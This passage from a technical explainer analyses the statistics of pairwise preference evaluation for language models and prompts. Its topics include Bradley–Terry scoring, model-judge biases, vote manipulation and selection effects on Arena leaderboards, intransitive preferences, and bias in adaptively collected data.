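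With 100 votes, the shop knows that it doesn't know. With 10,000, it has a statistically significant result in favour of the worse prompt.

The same three-point bias would not matter for a policy that wins 75% of the time. Bias is therefore a particular problem for adaptive selection, which drops the lopsided pairs early and uses its votes on the close ones. In the earlier example with four prompts, 78% of the votes went to the pair with a win probability of 0.55. A three-point bias against the better prompt would raise the minimum number of votes for that pair from 529 to about 3,300, and a bias of more than five points would reverse the result.

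A stopping rule does not protect against this bias, because its guarantee covers the judges' preference, which here differs from the customers'. With the votes settling at 49%, a procedure with a 5% error level would need at least 13,000 votes on average to decide, and would then nearly always name A. A uniform plan with a modest budget would more often end without a clear winner, which is a safer mistake.

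The order of two responses may influence model judges most when the responses are similar in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites 2024 research that found this effect.

### Style, position and human voters

People may vote for a reply because it is longer or has headings and bullet points. LMSYS (2024) added a second ranking that adjusts for the length of a response and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The usual way to do this is to add a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

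P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ·s))),

where s lists the differences in style between the two responses and γ holds the weights, which the fit estimates from the votes along with the scores. If A and B have equal scores but A's extra length is worth 0.2, A wins 55% of the votes. The adjusted ranking shows them level.

The adjustment covers only the listed features, so flattery or a confident tone still counts towards the score. It also doesn't separate padding from useful content. If a model's longer answers win because they contain a step that its shorter ones leave out, the formula attributes the win to length.

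The shop should not adjust for length, because the difference between A's short replies and B's step-by-step ones is a large part of what it wants to test. The votes would also contain little information for separating the effect of length from B's other qualities, since B's replies are nearly always longer. A taste for long replies is not a bias if the shop wants replies that customers like, so in that case it should count that taste. But if it wants customers to solve their problem on the first try, it should measure how often they do instead.

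Style weights from one setting may not suit another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects in its search arena, and it returned that leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied those effects.

A new source of votes can bring new biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In these votes, Arena found a bias towards the response on the left and another towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May 2026, it added a term for each bias to the scoring formula. The shop can avoid the first bias by randomising which prompt's reply appears on the left, but this does not address the second.

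### Ties, careless votes and organised votes

The rule for counting ties affects the measured gap between two models. Suppose A gets 400 votes, B gets 300, and 300 voters call a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 0.55, a lead of 35 Elo points. Dropping the ties gives 0.57, or 50 points. A's lead is about 3.8 standard errors in both cases, so the evidence that A is better barely changes. The rule can still change the order of a leaderboard, because some models tie more often than others.

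Careless voting mostly weakens the signal. If a share q of the votes are coin flips, a win probability of μ appears as

(1 − q)μ + q/2.

If 10% of votes are coin flips, a win rate of 0.55 becomes 0.545, and detecting the difference between the two policies takes about 23% more votes. Their order stays the same if careless voters judge all pairs equally often, but real votes aren't spread so evenly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

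People can bias a ranking deliberately by organising votes. Huang and colleagues also cite research in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. So few votes can be enough because they only have to overcome the gap between two models, however many votes there are in total. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led by two points with 27,189 votes. If its opponents were about equally strong, roughly 160 extra losses would have erased the lead. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because voters can often work out which model wrote a response.

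Arena has responded mainly with filters. In July 2025 it strengthened two of them. One removes repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes, and the other removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025 it began removing voters with statistically anomalous patterns. This filter has to separate people who vote arbitrarily from people with unusual tastes, which isn't always possible from the votes alone.

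### Weighting voters by reliability

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, estimate the reliability of each voter instead of simply keeping or removing them. They give voter k a number θₖ and assume that

P(voter k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))),

where R is a policy's score. If i is one unit better than j, a voter with θ = 2 prefers i with probability 0.88 and one with θ = 1 with probability 0.73. A voter with θ = 0 flips a coin, and a voter with a negative θ tends to choose the worse policy. The method estimates all the scores and all the θs together, so votes from people with a θ near zero hardly affect the ranking.

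The votes alone can't determine whether a ranking or its reverse is correct, because reversing the sign of every score and every θ gives exactly the same probabilities. When Liu and colleagues did not fix the direction, five runs from random starting points produced one ranking twice and its reverse three times. They solved the problem by requiring the θs to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are responsible.

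In tests of the method, up to half the voters had their votes corrupted, for example by turning wins into losses. The method detected these voters with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 90%. For all the types of corruption that affected rankings, it reduced the inconsistencies to about 30% of those from ordinary scoring. On the real, uncorrupted votes, its ability to predict which model would win improved only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

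The method needs many votes from each person, which open platforms rarely have. The original data contained 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses, an average of 2.5 per address. Liu and colleagues kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 votes. The method also measures reliability as agreement with the overall ranking, so a lawyer who notices errors that most voters miss could get a low θ and be given less weight despite being the best judge in the group. The method is better suited to a company with a fixed panel of reviewers, who can discuss the cases where they disagree.

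### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also be fragile when the votes are honest. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Because they refitted the scores, every reversal they report is real, although a smaller set might exist.

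| Votes | Judges | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two votes in the first row were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets affect scores more than expected results do because a vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the actual and expected results. A defeat lowers a model's score almost twice as much if the model had a 90% chance of winning as it would if the two models were evenly matched.

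This result means that the top two models were practically tied. It doesn't mean that the other 57,475 votes were useless, or that losing two votes at random would have changed the leader. In the same check on 109,892 professional basketball games, removing only 17 was enough to change the leading team. Confidence intervals, the conventional safeguard, were not always enough either. In some arenas they showed a single leader, but removing a small fraction of the votes still ended its sole lead.

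Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, so wider gaps between them could partly explain this.

### What model judges prefer

Early model judges had large biases, and research from 2024 and 2025 typically found that swapping the order of two responses changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides the most thorough recent measurements, based on about 541,000 judgments from 21 model judges. It presented each pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%.

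| Judge | Order bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

Newer and larger models were usually better judges, but neither brand nor release date reliably predicted how good a judge would be. The two worst judges gave the same verdicts more than 95% of the time when asked again. Repeating a question therefore reveals noise but not bias, since a judge that always chose the first response would give the same verdict every time.

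A judge's order bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) finds 329 cases in which order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict, and the model favoured the second response in 83% of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study with 29 questions, the same model favoured the first response on 21. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an order bias of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but on the *BayesJudge* summaries it favoured the second response in 794 cases and the first in one. A fixed correction for a judge's usual direction could therefore increase the bias on a new task.

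Presenting every pair in both orders, or choosing the order at random, stops the bias from favouring either policy but doesn't restore the lost information. If Qwen's 19.2 points came from choosing by position alone in 38% of cases, a true win probability of 0.55 would appear as 0.53, and the shop would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons.

Response length seems to affect verdicts much less than it did. Papers from 2023 reported large effects, but Norman and colleagues found correlations of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict. They used a single set of judging instructions and measured this bias on MT-Bench, whose responses come from old models, so a team with its own instructions should still check for length bias.

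Swapping the order can't remove a judge's preference for its own writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises findings from 2024 and 2025 that models favour their own outputs and, more generally, text with low perplexity, which is text they can easily predict. A judge may therefore favour a familiar style even when another model wrote the response. The shop's 12 prompts all run on one base model, so this bias should largely cancel, though a prompt that keeps the model's default style might gain a slight advantage. If the shop compares two base models and uses one of them as the judge, the bias directly skews the result.

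Judges may also have biases with no obvious name. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examines 23 pairs of systems on which people had a clear preference. On 22 of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference with only 25 verdicts per pair. People needed at least 50 votes on eight of the pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. But at every sample size tested, Anthropic's Sonnet judge failed to reliably reproduce people's preference on six pairs, its Opus judge on eight, and OpenAI's Luna on 16. For most of these failures, more verdicts would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Human votes can help to correct such a judge.

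### When comparing makes a judge worse

The case for preferences was that people and models compare responses more reliably than they score them. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether comparison is more reliable depends on the responses. Model judges either chose between two responses or scored each separately, and the study counted how often the result matched the human choice. The ordinary set contained responses from models answering normally, while each pair in the adversarial set included one response that looked polished but didn't follow the instruction.

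| Judge | Adversarial: separate scores | Adversarial: comparison | Ordinary: separate scores | Ordinary: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Pairwise comparison did better on ordinary responses but worse on deceptive ones. In 64 of 100 wrong comparisons, the judge correctly described the worse response's flaws but still chose it. Jeong and colleagues therefore had the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the adversarial set from 68% to 78%.

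These judges are now old, and the harm from comparison had almost disappeared with GPT-4o. The large advantage of comparison on ordinary responses may also be partly due to the scoring method. The ordinary test used plain marks, which can easily tie, while the adversarial test used finer scores.

The result is still relevant to adaptive systems that repeatedly compare prompts and rewrite the winners. Each round favours replies that the judge prefers, including those that exploit its weaknesses. After enough rounds, the candidates may resemble the adversarial set more than the ordinary one, even though nobody intended to deceive the judge. It is therefore sensible to check separately whether the replies follow instructions.

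### Choosing the best of many submissions

Unbiased votes can still produce a biased published score if a company tests several variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the published score is on average 1.54 × 5 ≈ 8 points too high. The average error is about 3 points with two variants and about 10 with 27.

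*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a company could test several variants of a model anonymously on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one it released. It counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

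The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and it estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Arena's figure is close to the calculated one. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points, or 5.4 if roughly a quarter of the votes are ties. The best of 50 equally good variants would therefore score 12 to 14 points too high. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise could produce. Most of such a gain would come from finding a variant that voters actually prefer.

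That kind of gain is not a statistical error, and Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model. The gain can still make a leaderboard unfair if some companies get many more attempts than others. Arena says that every provider has the same right to test variants and that large laboratories submit more of them.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. The 17-point difference is ordinary noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from it.

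Private testing also gives companies access to users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain in human votes. The experiment still makes some gain plausible, because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena users.

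Fresh votes correct the selection error, but only gradually if they are pooled with the old ones. If ten equally good variants each get 2,000 votes in private testing, the best score will be about 12 points too high. After that variant gets 2,000 more votes following release, its pooled score is still about 6 points too high, whereas using only the new votes removes the selection error at once. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps that label and still allows several private variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every result.

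The shop faces the same problem when it picks the best of its 12 prompts. If all the prompts were equally good and each average win rate had a standard error of two points, the winner would look more than three points better than it is. Choosing the top prompt is still reasonable, but the shop should not promise its managers the measured improvement. Another 500 comparisons between the winner and the current prompt, on new messages, would give an estimate without this bias, with a margin of error of about ±4.4 points.

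## Whether one score per policy describes the preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each policy one score for predicting its results against every opponent, on every kind of prompt and with every judge, but real preferences may not fit this formula.

Suppose the shop tests three new prompts, again called A, B and C. A beats B with probability 0.52 and C with probability 0.60, while B beats C with probability 0.80. There is no cycle, because A beats both others and B beats C. But the formula multiplies the odds along the chain from A to B to C, which would give A a win probability of 0.81 against C instead of 0.60.

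An ordinary mix of messages can produce these numbers. Suppose half the customers ask where their parcel is and half want a refund, and prompt A handles the parcel questions very well but the refund requests poorly.

| | Parcel messages | Refund messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| A beats C | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B beats C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Apart from rounding, the formula fits each type of message separately, but not the two types combined. A already wins nearly every parcel comparison with B, so its win rate on parcels can barely rise when it faces the weaker C instead.

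Differences between customers can also produce a cycle. Suppose a third of customers rank the prompts A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, although every customer is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it and notes that three such groups produce a cycle whenever each is smaller than half the population. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains cycles in language models' choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

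Conflicting criteria can have the same effect as conflicting customers. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking the models, and finds a cycle in 51 of 57 MMLU subjects. The search tries every set of three measures out of six and counts a subject if it finds even one cycle, so the result is weak evidence of how common cycles are in human votes.

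### Cycles in human votes

Gharat and colleagues examined four tables of human preferences from Arena. The text and search tables had a consistent order, while the vision and text-to-image tables contained cycles. The three win probabilities in the text-to-image cycle were 0.52, 0.52 and 0.51. This cycle could easily be noise, because distinguishing a win probability of 0.51 from 0.5 takes about 19,300 votes, and the check did not account for sampling error.

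All four tables also broke a stricter rule that Bradley–Terry implies. If one model beats a second and the second beats a third, the first should beat the third by at least the larger of those two margins. The shop's three prompts break this rule too. Preferences can break it without forming a cycle, so counting cycles understates how often Bradley–Terry is wrong.

A more sensitive test is to add up the log odds around a loop. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. For the shop's prompts, they sum to 0.08 + 1.39 − 0.41 = 1.06. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows how to split a table of pairwise differences into a part that one score per item explains and a cyclic remainder.

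*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures this remainder in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. It fits Bradley–Terry scores, simulates the votes 2,000 times from those scores, and compares the simulated remainders with the real one. The real votes had a larger cyclic part than chance would explain. But the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win, and was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

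Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Elo formula on about 1.5 million Arena votes. Their standard test did not reject it, but a second version with different extra variables did (p = 0.001). The failure made little difference to predictions. On a measure of error where a coin toss scores 0.693, Elo scored 0.6607, a system with several numbers per model scored 0.6611, and a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619. Richer systems can describe cycles, but they need more votes because they have more numbers to estimate.

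For human votes on text, then, the formula seems to be slightly wrong on average. A small error matters most when comparing models that are nearly equal, and adaptive rules assign most votes to those comparisons.

### Cycles in model judges' verdicts

Model judges can contradict themselves on a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare sets of three models on AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were similar in quality, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure.

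Published rates of intransitivity depend heavily on what counts as a violation. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes cases where the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. We would expect this pattern, which is not a cycle, from a judge that can't detect small differences but can detect their sum. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites research in which ties accounted for 85% to 90% of violations and more capable judges were not always more consistent.

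How common cycles appear also depends on whether one counts triples or documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four model judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic. Across all the criteria, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. A low rate of cyclic triples can produce a high share of documents with cycles, because eight summaries form 56 triples. A 1% rate spread evenly would give 43% of documents a cycle. Some documents had much higher rates, and on one of them 30% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles did not consistently bring the ranking closer to the human one.

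Most of these contradictions cancel out over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall preferences among 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders. Some models still changed places in the ranking when AlpacaEval compared them with a different reference model. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

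Xu and colleagues also propose an adaptive tournament that places a new model by comparing it with opponents near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes five opponents instead of 19. Its results nearly matched those of the full tournament, which suggests that the formula's errors were small in this data. When the errors are larger, the ranking can depend on which opponents are chosen.

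### How the selection rule changes the winner

When the formula is wrong, the fit gives the scores that come closest to the observed win rates, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Changing how the votes are divided among the pairs therefore changes the scores that the fit converges to, however many votes there are.

If each pair of the shop's three prompts gets 100 votes that match the true win probabilities, A wins 112 of its 200 comparisons (52 against B and 60 against the third prompt) and B wins 128 (48 against A and 80 against the third). The fitted scores must reproduce these totals, so B scores about 0.23 higher than A. The formula then predicts that A beats B 44% of the time, although the true rate is 52%.

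Now suppose 900 of 1,000 votes compare A with B, and 50 compare each of the other two pairs. The direct result dominates, and A comes out ahead of B by about 0.06.

| Share of votes on A against B | Fitted lead | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | B by 0.23 | 39 |
| 71% | None | 0 |
| 90% | A by 0.06 | 10 |

With 10,000 votes on each pair, the 95% margin on B's lead is about ±0.03. More votes would make the shop more certain that B leads under the equal plan and that A leads under the uneven one.

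Adaptive rules can easily spread votes unevenly across pairs. For these prompts, the ideal allocation for finding the policy that beats all others gives more than 99% of the votes to A against B. LMSYS reports that the early Chatbot Arena also deliberately concentrated votes on pairs of models of similar strength.

Tang and colleagues prove that, when all pairs are compared equally often and data is unlimited, Bradley–Terry scores rank policies by their average win rate. This order is correct if every better policy does at least as well as every worse one against each opponent. With uneven pairing, the fit can get the order wrong even when this condition holds. Weighting the votes can restore the effect of equal pairing, but someone must first decide that the ranking should reflect equal pairing.

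### Four meanings of "best"

The shop can define "best" directly from the win probabilities, without the formula. Of four common definitions, two make A the best and two make B the best.

| Target | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst matchup | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.20 | A |
| Average win rate | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.30 | B |
| Rank centrality | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | A |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.60 | B |

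LLM-PO scores each policy by its worst matchup, so a policy that beats every other one ranks first, however narrow its wins. B's much larger win over C does not raise B's score. This suits a shop that wants a prompt that would not lose a direct vote to any rival.

A policy's average win rate measures how well it does against a typical opponent. This suits a team that cares about the whole pool, but the result changes when someone adds or removes candidates.

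Rank centrality scores each policy by the share of time a hypothetical rater would spend on it. The rater keeps switching to other policies, choosing each one in proportion to how often it beats the current one. Beating a strong policy raises a score more than beating a weak one, because the rater spends more time on strong policies. A leads narrowly here, but its lead depends on the switching rule. In another common version, the rater draws a random opponent and switches only if that opponent wins. B then leads, with 45% of the rater's time to A's 38%.

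The equal-weight Bradley–Terry scores in the last row are averages of log odds, which give extra credit for near-total victories. Raising a win probability from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the log odds, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.4. The average win rate treats the two improvements as equal. (The 0.23 lead came from maximum likelihood with equal votes, while averaging log odds gives B a lead of 0.27. The two methods agree when the formula is right and can rank policies differently when it is wrong.)

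If one policy does at least as well as each rival against every opponent, it ranks first by worst matchup, average win rate and average log odds. The targets can favor different policies only if there is a policy like A, which wins its direct contests but does poorly against particular opponents. In the cycle with three equal groups of customers, the three policies tie on all four targets, and the shop has to decide which customers matter most.

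### Generalised ranking scores

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, put several of these targets into one framework. For each prompt x, let μ(x) be the table of win probabilities on that prompt. The analyst chooses a function F that turns such a table into scores, and the target is the average over prompts:

θ = E[F(μ(X))].

F can compute average win rates, rank centrality or equal-weight Bradley–Terry scores, and it can also handle ties.

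Applying F before averaging over prompts can change the winner, even between two policies. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time on 90% of prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. A then wins 50.5% of comparisons on average, which is more than B. But A's average log odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = −0.04, so B has the higher Bradley–Terry score. The log-odds scale gives more weight to A's heavy losses on the remaining 10% of prompts.

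Nobody has votes on every pair for every prompt, so Frauen and colleagues first train a model to predict the win probabilities from features of the prompt. A model judge's verdict can be one of these features. They apply F to the predictions, then use each real vote to correct the result by

(actual result − predicted result) × (effect of that pair on the score) / (selection probability).

A vote on a pair that doesn't affect the score makes no correction. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the correction reduced the error by 48% to 61%, depending on the target. A method that assumes Bradley–Terry had even lower error when the data followed that formula, but it lost this advantage when they didn't.

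Frauen and colleagues also derive a rule for allocating comparisons. If all comparisons cost the same and the target is the average win rate, the rule implies that a pair that splits 90–10 on a prompt should get 0.6 times as many votes as an evenly split pair. If the target is the Bradley–Terry score, it should get about 1.7 times as many, because log odds change quickly when the win rate is near 0 or 1. In their test, the best allocation had 4% to 15% less error than random choice, a difference within the experiment's margin of error. The choice of target mattered more than the savings from better allocation, at least for the shop's three prompts.

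The three targets gave broadly similar rankings of 20 models on about 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. The Bradley–Terry ranking differed most from the one published with the data.

### Rankings for each prompt, criterion or user

The shop's prompt A is better for messages about parcels and prompt B for messages about refunds, but a single ranking doesn't show this. If the shop can sort incoming messages by topic, it can use each prompt for the messages it handles better. Customers would prefer this combination to B alone in 74% of comparisons and to A alone in 72%.

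Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each model's score vary with features of the prompt:

score of model i on prompt x = β₀ᵢ + βᵢ·x.

For the shop, x could be 0 for a message about a parcel and 1 for one about a refund. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies separately to each value of x. Each feature adds another number to estimate for every model, so the margins of error widen. The method therefore calculates intervals for all the differences between scores and reports the ranks consistent with them. If there are five models, and one is clearly better than model M, two are clearly worse and one can't be distinguished from it, M's rank is 2 or 3.

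In an example with five older models from Arena's data, the estimated order changed with prompt length. For long prompts, the ranges were too wide to put several of the models in order. Reporting these ranges instead of a numbered list can keep a company from switching models because of a difference that may not exist.

Topic labels may be a poor way to divide prompts. "Mathematics" covers both recalling a formula and working through a long proof, and different models may be better at each. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) groups prompts partly by wording and partly by which models do better on them, with separate Bradley–Terry scores for each group. On three benchmarks, this improved the quality of rankings for new prompts by an average of 17.6 percentage points over human topic labels. Much of the advantage depends on making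 one comparison on each new prompt before predicting the rest. Without that comparison, the method was only about one point better than grouping by wording alone.

Sometimes the criteria conflict on the same message. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) have judges compare policies on one criterion at a time, such as code, mathematics or following instructions. Their method returns the Pareto frontier, which here means every policy that no other policy beats on all the criteria, rather than a single winner. A policy that is accurate but curt and one that is friendly but less accurate can both be on the frontier.

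The method proceeds in rounds:

1. For each undecided policy and each criterion, collect comparisons with opponents drawn at random from the full original list.
2. Estimate the policy's average win rate on each criterion.
3. Find the policy whose status is clearest. Accept it if it belongs on the frontier, or reject it if another policy is clearly better on everything.
4. Repeat step 3 until no remaining case is clear enough, then start a new round with a stricter target for precision.

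Drawing opponents from the full list keeps the average win rates comparable as policies drop out. On three Arena datasets, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. But under its formal guarantee, with 12 prompts, three criteria, a 5% error level and the default settings, the shop would collect nearly 47,000 comparisons before the method could reject a prompt that trails another by 30 points on every criterion. The theory also assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula holds within each criterion, so each policy has one score per criterion, and each score still has to fit all prompts and users.

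*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system for finding the best model for one user or team, who may not be able to say in advance what they want. The system keeps a set of possible hidden objectives and a probability for each. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that a user wants brief answers and 0.5 that they want thorough ones. The user then picks a reply that had an 80% chance of winning if they want thoroughness and a 30% chance if they want brevity. The probability that they want thoroughness rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

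CUPID uses these beliefs to choose the next two models, favouring those that look good or whose quality is still uncertain, within limits on money and the number of rounds. The user can also type a hint, such as asking for a cheap model. CUPID found well-matched models at a lower cost than the alternatives in experiments that included human studies. Each result applies to one user, so a shop with thousands of customers would still need a way to weigh their different tastes.

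### When one score is enough

A shop that must install one prompt for all its customers has to make a single decision anyway, however much the customers differ. If it draws test messages at random from its inbox, each win probability already weights messages about parcels and refunds by how often they arrive. A cycle among weak candidates doesn't matter, and a single score per candidate is a convenient way to eliminate them. The differences in Tang and colleagues' predictions are small, which supports using the simple formula for this purpose.

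The shop should choose the target before it sees the votes. If C is the prompt now in use, customers prefer B to it in 80% of comparisons and A to it in 60%, so B is a reasonable choice even though customers slightly prefer A to B. If the shop has already decided to drop C and is choosing only between A and B, the results against C are irrelevant and A is the better choice.

The evaluation should also compare the top two policies directly and check the result against the fitted scores. Here the equal-vote fit predicts that A wins 44% of comparisons with B. After 1,000 direct votes, the observed rate would be close to 52%, with a margin of about three points, enough to show that the scores are misleading for this pair.

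The score also holds only while the mix of messages stays the same. A beats B only while less than about 52% of the messages are about refunds. If that share rises to 60% after Christmas, A's win probability falls from 0.52 to 0.43, although neither prompt has changed.

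## Whether confidence intervals survive adaptive selection

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The proportion of experiments in which it actually does is called its coverage. The textbook interval, the observed win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the number of votes on a pair does not depend on how those votes turn out. An adaptive rule breaks this assumption because it uses the early votes, which are partly luck, to decide which pairs get more.

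### An unlucky start

Suppose the shop tests a new prompt against its current one, and customers like the two equally. The shop first runs 20 comparisons. If the new prompt wins fewer than 10, the shop drops it. Otherwise, the shop runs 80 more.

| First 20 comparisons | Share of runs | Average recorded win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 wins, dropped | 41% | 39.3% |
| 10 or more wins, 80 more comparisons | 59% | 51.5% |
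| All runs | 100% | 46.5% |

The true win rate is 50% throughout. After a lucky start, eighty more votes pull the recorded rate back toward 50%, but no later votes correct an unlucky start. The recorded rate is therefore 3.5 percentage points too low on average.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if a sampling rule meets two conditions, every option's average is too low in expectation, unless the option's number of observations doesn't depend on its own results. The rule must favour options with higher averages so far, and the results of an option it passes over must not affect its choice among the others. Common bandit algorithms meet both conditions, including Thompson sampling and rules based on optimistic estimates.

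In the smallest example, two options have success rates μ₁ and μ₂. Each gets one trial, and the third trial goes to whichever did better, or to option 1 after a tie. The bias of option 1's average is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, or about −6 percentage points if both rates are one half. The best option's average isn't always the least biased. In simulations of 500 rounds by Nie and colleagues, the estimate for the best option soon became accurate under a rule with confidence bounds, whereas a purely greedy rule sometimes abandoned that option after a bad start, and its estimate stayed too low.

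This is consistent with the earlier result that the winner of many tests looks too good. The prompts kept after the first 20 comparisons look slightly too good, at 51.5%, while the dropped ones look much too bad. The direction of the bias also depends on the rule. A rule that favours close contests gives few further votes to a pair that happens to start at 14 wins to 6, because the pair looks settled, so its exaggerated gap remains.

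The bias does limited harm for a single dropped prompt, because 20 votes give a margin of about ±22 points, and an interval that wide usually still includes 50%. It matters more when an analyst combines many such results into a scale.

### The precedent from school exams

Some examiners mark essays by comparative judgement, reading two at a time and saying which is better. A program then turns their verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores. The adaptive version pairs essays that seem similar in quality. Its supporters reported very high reliability from few comparisons, where reliability is the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays.

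In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic to above 0.8 even when the verdicts are random.

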